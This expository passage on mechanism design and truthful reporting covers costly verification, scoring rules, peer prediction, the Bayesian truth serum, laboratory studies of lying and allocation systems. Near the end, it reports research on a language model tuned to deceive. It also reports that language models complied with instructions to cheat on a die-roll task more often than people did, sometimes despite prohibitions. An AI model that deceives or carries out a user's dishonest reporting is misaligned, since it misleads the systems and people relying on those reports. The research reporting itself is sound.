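Checks cost money and fines don't, so a designer could save money by combining rare checks with very large fines. A fine of 9,900 would lower the necessary probability of detection, *p*, to 1%. But people who apply for help because they are badly off often can't pay large fines. If the most an applicant can pay is 25, *p* has to be 0.8. Because *p* is the probability of detecting a lie, an auditor must examine twice as many claims if an audit uncovers only half of all lies.

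Larger lies take more checking to deter. In the earlier example of home help, a man gained about 37 units by raising his reported misfortune from 2 to 10, and would have gained about 47 by raising it to 20 instead. With a fine worth 100 units, deterring the first lie requires a detection probability of 27%, and deterring the second requires 32%.

### One good and costly checks

A system that can't fine anyone can still withhold a good from a person whose claim proves false. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, worked out how best to use this threat when there is one good to give away, everyone wants it, and each check takes resources. The aim is to give the good where it has the most value by the system's own standard, such as need, while limiting the resources used on checks.

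Their solution is the *favoured-agent mechanism*. The designer names one favoured person in advance and sets a threshold. The system subtracts the cost of a check from each person's report to get a net report. If no one else's net report is above the threshold, the favoured person gets the good and the system checks no one. Otherwise, the system checks the person with the highest net report, who may be the favoured person, and gives them the good if their claim is true.

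For example, Ann, Bo and Cy apply for the only ground-floor flat in a building. Each person's need is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, independently of the others, and each check counts as a loss of 8 on the same scale. Ann is the favoured person. The best threshold is 32, so Bo or Cy has to report more than 40 to set off a check.

| Ann's need | Bo's need | Cy's need | What happens |
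|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | 30 | Ann gets the flat unchecked |
| 20 | 70 | 55 | The system checks Bo, who gets the flat |
| 80 | 70 | 55 | The system checks Ann, who gets the flat |

In the first row, Bo needs the flat more than Ann. He could report 75, but the system would check and refuse him. Ann's report matters only if a rival is above the threshold, and then she can't win without a check. The mechanism is therefore strategyproof.

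The threshold is the point at which checking and not checking are worth the same. Giving Ann the flat unchecked is worth 50 on average. Suppose the best rival is worth 32 after deducting the burden of a check. There is a 40% chance that Ann's need is below 40, in which case the rival gets the flat. Otherwise her need averages 70, or 62 after the deduction. Checking is therefore worth 0.4 × 32 + 0.6 × 62, which is also 50.

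The mechanism helps most when checks are expensive. The figures below are the average need of the person who gets the flat, minus the average cost of checks.

| Cost of a check | Lottery | Always check the highest claim | Favoured-agent mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50 | 67 | 67.6 |
| 32 | 50 | 43 | 53.2 |

Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that no other mechanism without payments does better on average. An ethical system would still have to explain to Bo why Ann is the favourite. When applicants look alike in advance, it can choose the favourite by lot and do just as well. When they don't, the best favourite is often someone whose claims are hard to check, which gives everyone a reason to make their own claims harder to check. Ben-Porath and colleagues point this out and add that people may see the favouritism as bias.

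Setting the threshold also requires knowing how needs are distributed. Bayrak, Koçyiğit and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, drop that assumption and look for the mechanism with the best worst-case average. It is still a favoured-agent mechanism, but its threshold depends heavily on what the designer knows. If she knows only that needs lie between 0 and 100, the threshold is 0, and she checks someone whenever a rival reports more than the cost of a check. If she also knows that each person's need averages 50, the threshold rises to 100, and Ann always gets the flat. If she knows, in addition, that the needs are independent, it falls to 50.

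Ben-Porath and colleagues also consider fines. If the flat is worth 1 to each applicant and a liar pays a fine of *f*, the system can carry out each otherwise certain check with probability 1/(1 + f), which is the audit condition again. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk's *Optimal Allocation With Ex Post Verification And Limited Penalties* (2017) covers the case where the truth comes out only after the system has handed over the good, and the penalty is too small to deter everyone. With many applicants, the best mechanism shortlists everyone above a threshold and some of the people below it, then draws the winner by lot. If the highest claim always won, people with weak claims would exaggerate and risk the penalty.

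Another result, from Ben-Porath and colleagues, is that an ethical system should value a partly checkable claim at the average for people with the same checkable facts. Suppose Ann's claim to the flat depends partly on her medical condition, which a doctor can confirm, and partly on how miserable the stairs make her, which no one can. Every applicant would report the greatest misery if it helped, so the system has to disregard those reports. If Ann suffers more than most people with her condition, her claim gets no extra weight.

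### Checking only the claims that decide

JEREMY chooses an action for a group instead of giving a good to one person. Erlanson and Kleiner (2019), in *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions*, study a yes-or-no decision in which the aim can be to maximize total value, as a utilitarian would. Each person can either cast a vote with a fixed baseline weight or claim a particular value. The system reduces each claim by the cost of a check, adds these to the votes, and checks a claim only if the person would have lost without that claim.

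Suppose Ann, Bo and Cy are deciding whether to install a lift. A check costs 5, which is subtracted from any claim, and a plain vote counts as 10. Ann can't manage the stairs and claims the lift is worth 40 to her, which counts as 35. Bo and Cy would lose 12 and 14 from the building work. Claims of those sizes would count for less than 10, so both cast plain votes against, and the total is 15 in favour. If Ann had cast a plain vote, the total would have been −10, so the system checks her claim before it approves the lift. If her true value were only 12, the check would expose the lie and the lift would be rejected, as it would have been if she had been honest.

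Honesty is the best strategy here if the others are honest, but two liars can protect each other from being checked. In an example from Erlanson and Kleiner, checks are free and a plain vote counts as 1. One person would lose 5 from a project and two others would gain 2 each, so the project should fail. If the two supporters both claim 6, the project passes, and it would still pass if either of them had cast a plain vote. Neither claim is decisive, so the system checks neither. Bo and Cy used the same trick against the VCG mechanism when they objected to Ann's trumpet.

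Unreliable checks limit how much influence a strong claim can have. If a check exposes a lie with probability *p*, a person with the strongest case can be at most 1/(1 − p) times as likely to get their way as a person with the weakest case. For example, if checks expose half of all lies and the weakest case succeeds 20% of the time, the strongest case can succeed at most 40% of the time, however urgent it is. The system must also check some claims that weren't decisive. Otherwise a liar would risk nothing, because getting caught would only leave him with the decision he would have got by telling the truth.

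### Scoring a likelihood

When an event is public, a system can reward people for accurate forecasts. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a *quadratic scoring rule* in 1950. If someone reports a probability *r*, the penalty is (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it doesn't. Suppose Bo thinks there is an even chance that his boiler will fail this winter.

| Bo's report | Penalty if it fails | Penalty if it doesn't | Average penalty |
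|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.34 |

If his true belief is *q*, his average penalty is (r − q)² + q(1 − q). His report affects only the first term, which is smallest when *r* equals *q*. The squaring is essential because if the penalty were the plain distance between the report and the outcome, someone who believed 0.8 would expect a penalty of 0.32 for reporting 0.8 and only 0.20 for reporting 1.

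This works if Bo cares only about his score. If reporting 0.8 would get him a new boiler worth £100 to him, the rule must take more than £100 from him on average to deter the lie. The lie adds 0.09 to his average penalty, so each point of penalty must cost him over £1,111. On a continuous scale, he would still gain from small exaggerations. If his gain rose steadily from nothing at a report of 0 to £100 at a report of 1, he would do best to overstate the risk by 100/(2 × 1,111), or about 4.5 percentage points. JEREMY's use of three likelihoods helps here, because the smallest possible lie is 0.3.

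A successful lie may also be impossible to check. If the system replaces Bo's boiler, nobody will find out whether the old one would have failed. Forecasts about any action that the system rejects have the same problem. To keep people honest, the system could leave one boiler in twenty in place at random, whatever the reports, and multiply the penalty by 20 in those cases. But an honest person who reported 0.8 and whose boiler survived would then owe more than £14,000, and some families would spend the winter with a boiler that the system predicted would fail. Aversion to risk can also distort reports, which is one reason to test such rules in the laboratory.

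### Judging luck from records

The economist John Roemer developed a way to separate luck from effort without asking people about either. In *Equality of Opportunity* (1998), he first lists circumstances that people can't be held responsible for, such as their parents' education. He then groups people who share the same circumstances and measures each person's effort by their rank within the group. He treats people at the same rank in different groups as having tried equally hard, so he attributes any difference between their results to circumstances.

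Suppose Ann and Bo apply for a retraining scheme that looks at how many of the past 60 months they have worked. Ann grew up poor in a town that lost its main employer, while Bo grew up comfortably in a prosperous city.

| | Months worked | Rank in own group | Months worked at that rank in Bo's group | Gap due to circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 30 | Ahead of 80% | 54 | 24 |
| Bo | 40 | Ahead of 30% | 40 | 0 |

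Bo has worked more, but by Roemer's standard Ann has tried harder and has lost 24 months to bad luck. Neither had to report a luck weight. A system could take their birthplaces, their parents' schooling and their months of work from records, and Ann would find the first two hard to change.

The method misses any luck that isn't on the list. If Bo lost a year to a car accident that wasn't his fault, his rank drops as if he had been lazy. A longer list would catch more kinds of luck, but ten yes-or-no circumstances already make 1,024 groups. With 5,000 applicants, that leaves fewer than five people per group on average, too few for a rank to mean much.

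Someone also has to decide what goes on the list of circumstances, and philosophers disagree about what belongs there. According to Kuppler and colleagues, Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity calls for equal chances among people with the same native talent and the same willingness to use it. This lets talent affect results. A luck egalitarian might list talent as a circumstance to correct for, but no one knows how to measure it.

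### Answers that nobody can check

Other people's answers can sometimes take the place of evidence. In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed *peer prediction*, which scores a report by how well it predicts someone else's.

Suppose a system asks the residents of a care home whether they are content. Everyone believes that the home is equally likely to be good or bad, and 80% of residents are content in a good home and 20% in a bad one. If Bo is content, he should think the home is good with probability 0.8. The chance that Cy is content too is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. If Bo isn't content, that chance is 0.32. The system uses Bo's answer to forecast Cy's answer in this way, then applies the quadratic rule to the forecast. If Cy is honest and Bo is content, Bo's average penalty is 0.22 if he tells the truth and 0.35 if he lies.

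But the residents could also agree to say "content" whatever they feel. The forecast is then 0.68, Cy always answers "content", and the penalty falls to 0.10. Nobody would gain by leaving this agreement, so it is an equilibrium too. The residents are better off in it than if they were all honest, but their answers give the system no information about how they feel. The designer also needs to know the probabilities in advance.

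### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004, the psychologist and economist Dražen Prelec published a method that doesn't require the designer to know these probabilities, the *Bayesian truth serum*. Each person answers the question and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. Someone who gives answer *k* scores

log(xₖ/ȳₖ) + α Σⱼ xⱼ log(yⱼ/xⱼ)

where xⱼ is the share of people who actually give answer *j*, yⱼ is this person's prediction of that share, ȳⱼ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions, and α is a positive constant. The second term rewards accurate predictions. The first, the information score, is high when an answer turns out to be more common than people predicted.

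That rewards honesty because people treat their own experience as evidence about others. In the care home, content residents predict that 68% will be content, and the rest predict 32%. If the home is good and everyone is honest, 80% say they are content, while the geometric mean of the predictions is 58%. "Content" is then surprisingly common and scores ln(0.80/0.58), or about 0.31. A content resident doesn't know whether the home is good, so she gives a probability of 0.8 that it is and 0.2 that it isn't.

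| Answer | Information score in a good home | Information score in a bad home | What a content resident expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 0.31 | −0.62 | 0.13 |
| Not content | −0.62 | 0.31 | −0.43 |

Dishonest equilibria exist here too. If everyone swaps the words "content" and "not content" in both their answers and their predictions, the scores are the same as under honesty. But Prelec showed that no equilibrium has higher expected information scores than the honest one, so agreeing on a single answer no longer beats telling the truth. The proof requires many respondents who start from the same beliefs.

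It also assumes that people care about their scores and not about what the system does with their answers. In the example, a content resident who lies loses 0.56 points. If saying that she is unhappy would bring her £50 in compensation, each point has to be worth about £90 to keep her honest. One answer among thousands rarely changes a decision, so these methods suit large surveys, such as one about the moral weights that a program should use. They are of little use for Ana and Ben, who want the same room. Both methods also need people's answers to be related, and Ana's pleasure in the room may be unrelated to Ben's.

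Both methods were designed for short answers, but researchers have begun to extend peer prediction to ordinary writing. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024), by Yuxuan Lu and colleagues, uses a language model to estimate how likely one reviewer's text is, given another's. On average, human reviews of machine-learning papers scored higher than reviews written by GPT-4, which scored higher than those written by GPT-3.5. The guarantee of honesty is approximate and depends on how well the model estimates these likelihoods.

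Later work applies the idea to the honesty of language models. In 2025, Baiting Chen and colleagues proposed a game in which several models judge another model's answers and earn rewards based on how their judgements relate to one another. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), Tianyi Alex Qiu, Micah Carroll and Cameron Allen used peer prediction to train a model that had earlier been tuned to deceive, restoring most of its lost truthfulness without an answer key. A model's only incentive in such an experiment is its training reward, so we can learn little from these results about an applicant who wants a flat.

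### Observing people instead of asking them

A designer who finds reports hard to trust might instead infer need or misfortune from what people do, but people then change what the system observes. *Strategic Classification* (2016), by Moritz Hardt, Nimrod Megiddo, Christos Papadimitriou and Mary Wootters, makes this point with the example of a school that admits children partly by the number of books at home, because that number is correlated with later success. Once parents know this, they can fill the house with books that nobody reads.

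In one model, the designer announces a rule, and each person changes their recorded features if the benefit is greater than the cost. Suppose a programme offers help worth £300 to people with savings below £6,000, and hiding savings costs 10p for every pound hidden. People with between £6,000 and £9,000 will hide enough to qualify. A designer who expects this can lower the limit to £3,000. People with less than £6,000 can still qualify by spending less than £300 on hiding savings, but people with more would have to spend more than the help is worth.

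The right people can now qualify, but only by cheating. Someone with £5,000 has to spend £200 to hide £2,000, and she gets nothing if she is too honest to do it. In 2019, Smitha Milli and colleagues found that this burden on people who ought to qualify anyway can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups. The problem has also arisen in practice, with the eligibility scores of welfare programmes.

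Features that are hard to change are safer, which favours Roemer's use of birthplace and parents' schooling. But some changes are welcome. If a system gives priority to people who attend physiotherapy, more people may attend and recover, which is a better result than people buying books they don't read.

### Privacy and missing documents

Checking Ann's claim to a flat may mean reading her medical file, and judging it from her behaviour may mean watching her for months. The favoured-agent mechanism intrudes fairly little, because it checks at most one applicant. But Ben-Porath and colleagues count only the cost of a check to the system. When they add a cost to the honest applicant, the best mechanism in their model does not change, because the system's objective leaves out that cost, which a utilitarian program ought to include.

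Mistaken checks can do more harm than intrusive ones. Suppose a check exposes 90% of liars, but also fails 5% of honest people who have documents and 60% of honest people who don't. With a gain of 100 and a fine of 400, the system has to check about 22% of claims to deter lying. An honest applicant with documents has a 1.1% chance of losing the benefit and paying the fine, for an average loss of about 6. Without documents, the chance is 13% and the average loss is 67, out of a benefit of 100. A larger fine with fewer checks leaves these averages unchanged but increases the loss from each mistake. Waiving the fine for people who lack documents would help them, but liars could then claim to have lost theirs.

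People may lack documents because of the misfortune they are reporting, such as a fire, a flight from war or an assault they never told the police about. Relying on existing records instead of asking for papers does not solve the problem, because a system will make more mistakes about people who appear in few records. Kuppler and colleagues argue that people may deserve or need different amounts, but that everyone should face the same probability of error.

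Erlanson and Kleiner's baseline weight offers a partial remedy, because it gives some weight to people who have no evidence. They suggest that the European Commission might similarly assume a standard efficiency gain when it reviews a merger, even if the companies document none. In a welfare system, the baseline would have to be available to everyone, including people whose true claims are weaker than the baseline.

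## What laboratory experiments found

In a laboratory, experimenters can assign people their true values, or draw the values at random, and then compare them with what people report. They can also change one thing at a time, such as the reward or the instructions, to see whether it makes people misreport. Standard theory predicts that people lie whenever they would benefit and nobody can catch them, and tell the truth whenever honesty serves them best, but many participants don't follow either prediction.

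### Lying about a die

In 2013, Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi published a simple test of the first prediction. Each participant rolls a die in private, reports the result and earns more for some numbers than for others. The experimenter can't tell whether a particular person lied, but she knows how often each number should come up, so she can measure how much the group as a whole exaggerates.

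Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 90 studies of this kind, with 44,390 people in 47 countries. Some studies used coins or coloured balls instead of dice. To compare results across studies, Abeler and colleagues put every report on one scale, where 0 is the average payoff from honest reporting and 1 is the highest payoff available. The average was 0.234, so people took less than a quarter of what they could have gained by lying.

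If a die pays $1 a point, an honest group earns an average of $3.50 per person, and a group that always reports a six earns $6. A score of 0.234 corresponds to an average of about $4.09. With a coin that pays for heads, the same score means that about 62% of people report heads. If everyone who throws heads reports it truthfully, about 23% of those who throw tails lie.

The size of the reward made almost no difference to the score. The maximum gain ranged from a few cents to $50. Each extra dollar lowered the score by 0.005 in comparisons between studies and raised it by 0.003 within studies. Even at the within-study rate, an extra $50 would raise the score by only 0.15. But a ground-floor flat or a year of home help is worth far more than $50, so a trend across such small sums is a poor guide to what people would do to get either.

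Two other results are relevant to decisions about who gets what. In most of the studies the money came from the experimenter, but people behaved much the same in the almost a dozen where it came from another participant. People who reported repeatedly also exaggerated less.

Many people who lied exaggerated less than they could have. In studies with six possible results, people reported the second-best more often than one time in six, although a liar could just as easily have claimed the best.

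A system can't correct for this by subtracting the average exaggeration from everybody's figure, because that would penalise honest people and leave the liars ahead of them. In the earlier home help example, the man who inflated his misfortune got more when the other applicant was honest than when she exaggerated too.

Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig's *The truth about lies* (2019) covers a wider range of tasks, with 565 experiments and 44,050 choices. Besides dice and coins, it includes games in which one person can mislead another, and puzzles that participants mark themselves. They did the analysis partly because earlier findings about when people lie conflicted, which is a reason not to treat 0.234 as a constant of human nature.

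### Why people hold back

Abeler and colleagues also ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people to find out why so many forgo the money. In one, people drew from an urn and earned more for reporting one of two results. When the share of winning draws in the urn rose from 10% to 60%, the share of people who lied to claim a win rose by almost 30 percentage points. A dislike of lying alone can't explain this, because the lie is the same in both cases. A wish to look honest could, because claiming a win looks more suspicious when few people win honestly.

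People also lied less when a computer recorded their true draw, even though the experimenters used a double-blind procedure to reassure them that lying would have no later consequences. Leading people to expect more lies from others made no significant difference. Abeler and colleagues conclude that people want both to be honest and to look honest.

If the same holds for hardship, a system that asks about bad luck may receive more false claims of common misfortunes, such as back pain, than of rare ones. However, claims about hardship differ greatly from claims about coloured balls, and an applicant may also find a common complaint easier to describe convincingly.

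### From a die to a feeling

Someone who rolls a 2 and reports a 5 knows that she has lied. But when Ana chooses between "somewhat pleasurable" and "very pleasurable" for the quiet room, there may be no exact figure for her to misstate. If she hesitates between the two and picks "very" because it will get her the room, she may not think she is lying, and she may be right, since an answer is a misreport only if she knows it is false.

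Abeler and colleagues can reproduce their data with a model in which lying lowers a person's utility by a fixed amount, plus an amount that rises with the probability that the report looks like a lie. Ana may avoid both losses when she slightly misreports a feeling, because she has told no clear lie and nobody has a distribution of true feelings to compare with her answer. People therefore probably take a larger share of the available gain when they report pleasure than when they report a die roll. They may still exaggerate less in absolute terms, since it's hard to convince oneself that mild dislike is delight. But a small exaggeration can be enough, as Chloe could have won the shared study by moving one step on JEREMY's scale of likelihoods.

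An experimenter can measure this kind of shading without knowing anyone's true feelings. She can tell a random half of the participants that their answers will decide who gets something, tell the other half that theirs won't, and compare the averages. The difference shows how much the first half shaded as a group, but not which participants did it, which a designer would need to know to adjust individual scores.

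### The pivotal mechanism

Experimenters have also tested whether people tell the truth when they can't gain by lying. Many of these tests use the *pivotal mechanism*, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism applied to a yes-or-no decision about a shared project. The experimenter assigns each participant a value for the project and pays them accordingly, so she and the participant both know the true value.

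Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000) report in *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods* that truthful reporting failed far more badly than they had expected, for reasons they couldn't identify. Their participants worked in groups of five or ten, and each knew only their own value. According to *The Pivotal Mechanism Versus the Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Homma, Shen and colleagues, 2018), fewer than 10% of the bids were truthful.

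One explanation, from Mori and Kawagoe (2001), is that in any particular situation under this mechanism, some false reports do just as well as the truth. In the earlier trumpet example, Bo pays the same £5 for his quiet whether he reports his true −20 or a false −6 or −100. Only −20 is safe whatever the others report, but he can't learn that from his own bills.

Mori and Kawagoe explained the rule to participants and also gave some of them a table of the payoffs from each combination of bids. Homma and colleagues report that the tables raised the share of truthful bids from 16% to 47%, which left more than half of the bids false.

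Another weakness of many strategyproof mechanisms, according to Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007), is that they also have equilibria with the wrong outcome. The two-person project from Homma and colleagues' experiment can illustrate this. The project costs 20, split equally, and is worth 9 to one person (say, Ann) and 13 to the other (Bo). They should go ahead because the total value of 22 is more than the cost, and they do if both report honestly.

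But suppose Ann reports 0 and Bo reports 10, so the project fails. Bo would have to report 20 to rescue it, and he would then pay 20 in total for something worth 13 to him. Ann prefers failure, because her half of the cost is more than the project is worth to her. Neither can do better by changing only their own report, even though honesty would have been at least as good for each of them whatever the other did.

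Saijo and colleagues call a mechanism *secure* if it is strategyproof and has no equilibria with a wrong outcome. Suppose Ann wants a shared office at 22 degrees and Bo wants it at 18. Each person's loss is the square of the difference between the actual temperature and their ideal. The system sets the temperature to the average of the two reported ideals and charges each person the loss that the other's report implies.

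| | Both honest | Ann reports 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 20 | 21 |
| Ann's discomfort | 4 | 1 |
| Ann's payment | 4 | 9 |
| **Ann's total loss** | **8** | **10** |

Every misreport changes the temperature here, so misreporting always leaves Ann worse off, whatever Bo reports. Ann and Bo each have exactly one best report.

In *Secure Implementation Experiments* (2006), Cason and three colleagues compared a mechanism of this type with one that has many equilibria, and found clear differences in how often people chose their best strategy. Saijo (2004), in *Design Science*, summarises the result as a success for the secure mechanism and a failure for the other. He was one of the experimenters and had helped to develop the theory, so his view is not neutral, but Homma and colleagues also describe the difference as significant. People may have done better with the secure mechanism because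 there was no bad equilibrium to fall into, or because each mistake cost them money and taught them something, and the experiment can't easily separate these two explanations.

Paul Healy's 2006 comparison of five mechanisms fits either explanation. Groups of five chose the level of a shared good from a continuous range, and the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism gave the most efficient results. Saijo says that hardly any secure mechanisms exist apart from a special type of Groves mechanism, so most of the yes-or-no questions that an ethical adviser handles can't be settled with one.

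Homma and colleagues tested the pivotal mechanism against a plain collection, in which each person offers a contribution and the project goes ahead if the offers cover the cost. Participants saw only payoff tables, with no explanation of either rule. The pivotal mechanism led to the right decision more often, but the collection left people with more money overall and left fewer of them worse off than before. The pivotal mechanism's payment rules are part of the reason. Even if Ann and Bo are both honest, Ann pays 10 for something worth 9 to her, and Bo pays an extra 1 that goes to neither of them.

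### Obvious strategyproofness

A mechanism can be strategyproof without its users recognizing it. Li (2015), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, defines a stricter standard. A strategy is *obviously dominant* if, at the first point where a person could depart from it, the worst result of following it is at least as good as the best result of departing. A mechanism that gives everyone such a strategy is *obviously strategyproof*.

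Suppose an item is worth $10 to a bidder. In a sealed auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, her best strategy is to bid $10. But if she bids $11 she might win at $6, and if she bids $10 she might lose. To see that $11 is still no better, she has to consider each possible rival bid. In an auction with a rising price, she only has to decide whether to stay in. If she leaves at $8 she gets nothing, and staying until $10 can't make her lose money, so she doesn't have to think about anybody else's bid.

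Li compared the two kinds of mechanism with 144 students in 36 groups of four. Besides the auctions, he used a serial dictatorship, which hands out four cash prizes to people in order of a random priority score. In the ordinary version, everyone submits a ranking of the prizes and a computer assigns them in turn. In the obviously strategyproof version, each person picks from the remaining prizes on their turn. Li then ran a single round of the serial dictatorship with 404 new participants and prizes worth up to $15, twelve times the earlier maximum.

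| | Strategyproof | Obviously strategyproof |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in auction price, rounds 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Average error in auction price, rounds 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Prize games with a wrong outcome, rounds 1–5 | 43% | 8% |
| Prize games with a wrong outcome, rounds 6–10 | 29% | 7% |
| Prize games with a wrong outcome, one round at higher stakes | 40% | 8% |

The auction errors are large, since a winner who faced only ideal bidders would make a profit of about $4. The prize results are more surprising, because everyone could see how much each prize was worth and only had to put four amounts in order. In the ten-round version, 29% of the rankings contained an error. The most common error was to put the second-best prize first, perhaps because people thought they had little chance of getting the best. Li's participants had nothing to gain from doing this, and in the single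 round at higher stakes a wrong ranking cost $2.30 on average.

In *Obviousness around the clock*, Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch dispute the explanation for the auction results. They tested each difference between a sealed bid and a rising price separately. Deciding step by step as the price rises, which is supposed to make the best strategy obvious, had no significant effect. Feedback did, including information about when other bidders drop out, which in theory is irrelevant. Li's result for the prizes doesn't depend on these auctions, and the gap there is too large to ignore. It seems reasonable to let people choose from what is available when a system can work that way, even if it isn't certain why this helps.

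A system often can't be made obviously strategyproof. Li proves that no obviously strategyproof mechanism can carry out *top trading cycles*, a standard strategyproof method for exchanging goods such as flats, when there are three or more people. He also shows that when a mechanism decides who receives a good and uses payments, it can be obviously strategyproof only if it is essentially a rising-price auction.

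### Explaining the reward

Scoring rules pay people for reporting accurate probabilities. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) found that people who understood the rule were less honest than those who didn't, although understanding it should make people more honest. They told participants the objective probability of an event and asked them to report it. An accurate report gave participants the best chance of winning a fixed prize. Paying in chances of a prize, instead of money, removes the distortion that risk aversion can cause.

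In the working paper that preceded the article, more than 40% of reports were false when participants had full information about the incentives, and only 15% of participants told the truth every time. Reports were most accurate when the experimenters described the incentives without numbers. False reports tended towards the middle of the scale.

The arithmetic of the quadratic rule suggests how this could occur. Suppose the event has a 20% chance of happening, and a person's chance of winning the prize is 1 minus the quadratic penalty.

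| Report | Chance of the prize if the event happens | Chance if it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | 96% | 84% |
| 30% | 51% | 91% | 83% |

Someone who raises their reported probability from 20% to 30% gains 15 points in one case and loses 5 in the other. That looks like a good trade to anyone who overlooks that the first case is only a quarter as likely. Danz and colleagues also let people choose directly among such pairs of chances, without asking them for a belief, and most didn't choose the best pair. So the problem is partly how people read the incentives, not only how they feel about honesty.

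Telling people only that honest reporting is in their interest, while keeping the formula secret, depends on their believing the designer. The objection already raised to secret formulas also applies.

Weaver and Prelec (2013) had better results with the Bayesian truth serum, which pays more for answers that are more common than people predicted. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, they asked people which brand names, scientific terms and similar items they recognised. A third of the items were invented. People whose pay depended on their serum scores claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items than people in control groups, even when the experimenters also gave them a reason to exaggerate. The serum worked better than a solemn oath to tell the truth.

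Some participants received these payments with no explanation of the formula. They claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on, which suggests that they learned from the payments alone. Ana couldn't learn this way from a single decision about a room. Her housemates also can't check her answers with anything like an invented brand name, because she might really feel any level of pleasure she reports.

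### People who don't know their own figures

Li's participants knew what each prize was worth because they were shown the amount. Outside the laboratory, someone can be willing to report a value truthfully but unable to express it as a number. A better payment rule doesn't help this person, so the designer has to change the question. If the problem is instead that people misunderstand the rule, a simpler procedure may help.

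Budish and Kessler (2022) tested this ability in *Can Market Participants Report Their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?* with 132 MBA students at the Wharton School, which was considering a new way to allocate places on courses. The students gave courses numerical values and could adjust the value of taking two courses together. A computer then found prices at which every student could buy the best schedule they could afford with a roughly equal budget of play money. In a large class, a student has almost nothing to gain from reporting a false value under this mechanism, so most errors should come from the difficulty of reporting values rather than from strategy.

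The experimenters couldn't observe the students' true values, so they asked each student to choose between pairs of complete schedules and compared the choices with the values the student had entered. The students preferred the schedules they got from the new mechanism to those from the existing auction, and envied one another less. But their choices sometimes contradicted the values they had entered, and these errors made the results noticeably worse. Students found it harder to report how strongly they preferred one course to another than which one they preferred. Wharton later adopted the mechanism, with changes to how it asks for preferences.

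This is moderately good news for systems that use cardinal reports, since the students' imperfect reports still led to better results than the auction. But the students had an easier task than JEREMY's users, because they were comparing courses for themselves and the mechanism didn't require one student's 80 to mean the same as another's, as JEREMY's sum would. The experiment therefore didn't test whether people can put their values on a common scale.

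### Higher stakes, practice and advice

Li's larger prizes didn't reduce the errors, but $15 is a small sum. An applicant for a flat has more reason to study the rules than a student in a ten-minute experiment, and also more reason to lie. Studying the rules would make false reports less common, while the stronger motive to lie would make them more common. Researchers can't ethically test which effect is larger by randomly assigning people real hardship.

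People learn to use some mechanisms quickly and others very slowly. In Li's sealed-bid auction, errors fell significantly within ten rounds, but not in the version with an unfamiliar extra rule. Saijo cites work by Yan Chen and colleagues on the Groves–Ledyard mechanism, another method for financing shared goods. The same people had to play it for several hundred rounds before they converged on the equilibrium. Saijo argues that a mechanism that takes even 100 rounds has hardly any practical use. Some people may face an ethical decision system only once in their lives, with no chance to practice.

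They may, however, get advice from people who have faced it before. Li left advice out of his instructions because participants might have followed it just to please him. Outside the laboratory, a caseworker might tell an applicant that honesty is safe, and people on an online forum might explain which answers score highest. A mechanism that people misunderstand in their first ten rounds could work better or worse after ten years of such advice, and a 90-minute experiment can't measure that effect.

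### When software makes the report

Lying feels different when software makes the report. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour*, repeated the die-roll task but had some people instruct a program to report for them. About 95% of people were honest when they made the reports themselves. Among those who instructed the program by choosing a goal on a scale from accuracy to profit, only 12% to 16% were honest. They never had to state a false number or tell the program to lie.

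In further experiments, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a language model or another person. They didn't always ask the model to cheat more than they asked the person to. But when the instructions called for complete dishonesty, the language models were much more likely than people to comply. Explicitly prohibiting cheating on the particular task reduced compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. The models tested are several generations old, and newer ones may refuse more often, but the findings about how people give instructions are less likely to become outdated.

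Ana may show less restraint than people do with dice if she can tell an assistant to "get me the quiet room" and let it choose the figures. She could truthfully say that she never entered a false value. The definition of a misreport depends on what the reporter knows, so it's unclear how to apply it when Ana knows the truth and the assistant chooses the number.

Software might remove the errors that people make under strategyproof mechanisms. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evidence from the Synthetic Laboratory*, using models from the GPT-4 family in more than 1,000 auctions. Like Li's students, the models came closer to the theoretical prediction in obviously strategyproof auctions than in others. They improved considerably when prompted to consider whether they could gain by changing their bid. An assistant that reasons this way would report honestly under a strategyproof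 mechanism but, unless restrained, would exaggerate as much as it could under JEREMY's sum.

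## What happened in working allocation systems

The systems in this section allocate health insurance, livers, hearts, housing and university places according to what someone has reported about need or preference. Unlike ethical calculators such as JEREMY, they don't ask anyone to rate their pleasure, and nobody built them to carry out a moral theory. But the goods are worth far more than laboratory prizes, so these systems are the nearest thing to field evidence on how people would treat an ethical system that distributed something they badly wanted. Because no experimenter assigned the true values, researchers have to infer from other evidence which reports were false.

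### A poverty score and its threshold

In the 1990s Colombia's government began using a poverty score to decide who could get subsidised health insurance. Interviewers went door to door in poorer neighbourhoods and recorded each family's schooling, earnings, housing and utilities. A computer program converted the answers into a score from 0, for the poorest, to 100, and urban families scoring 47 or less qualified. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the program, but each municipality ran its own interviews and processed its own data.

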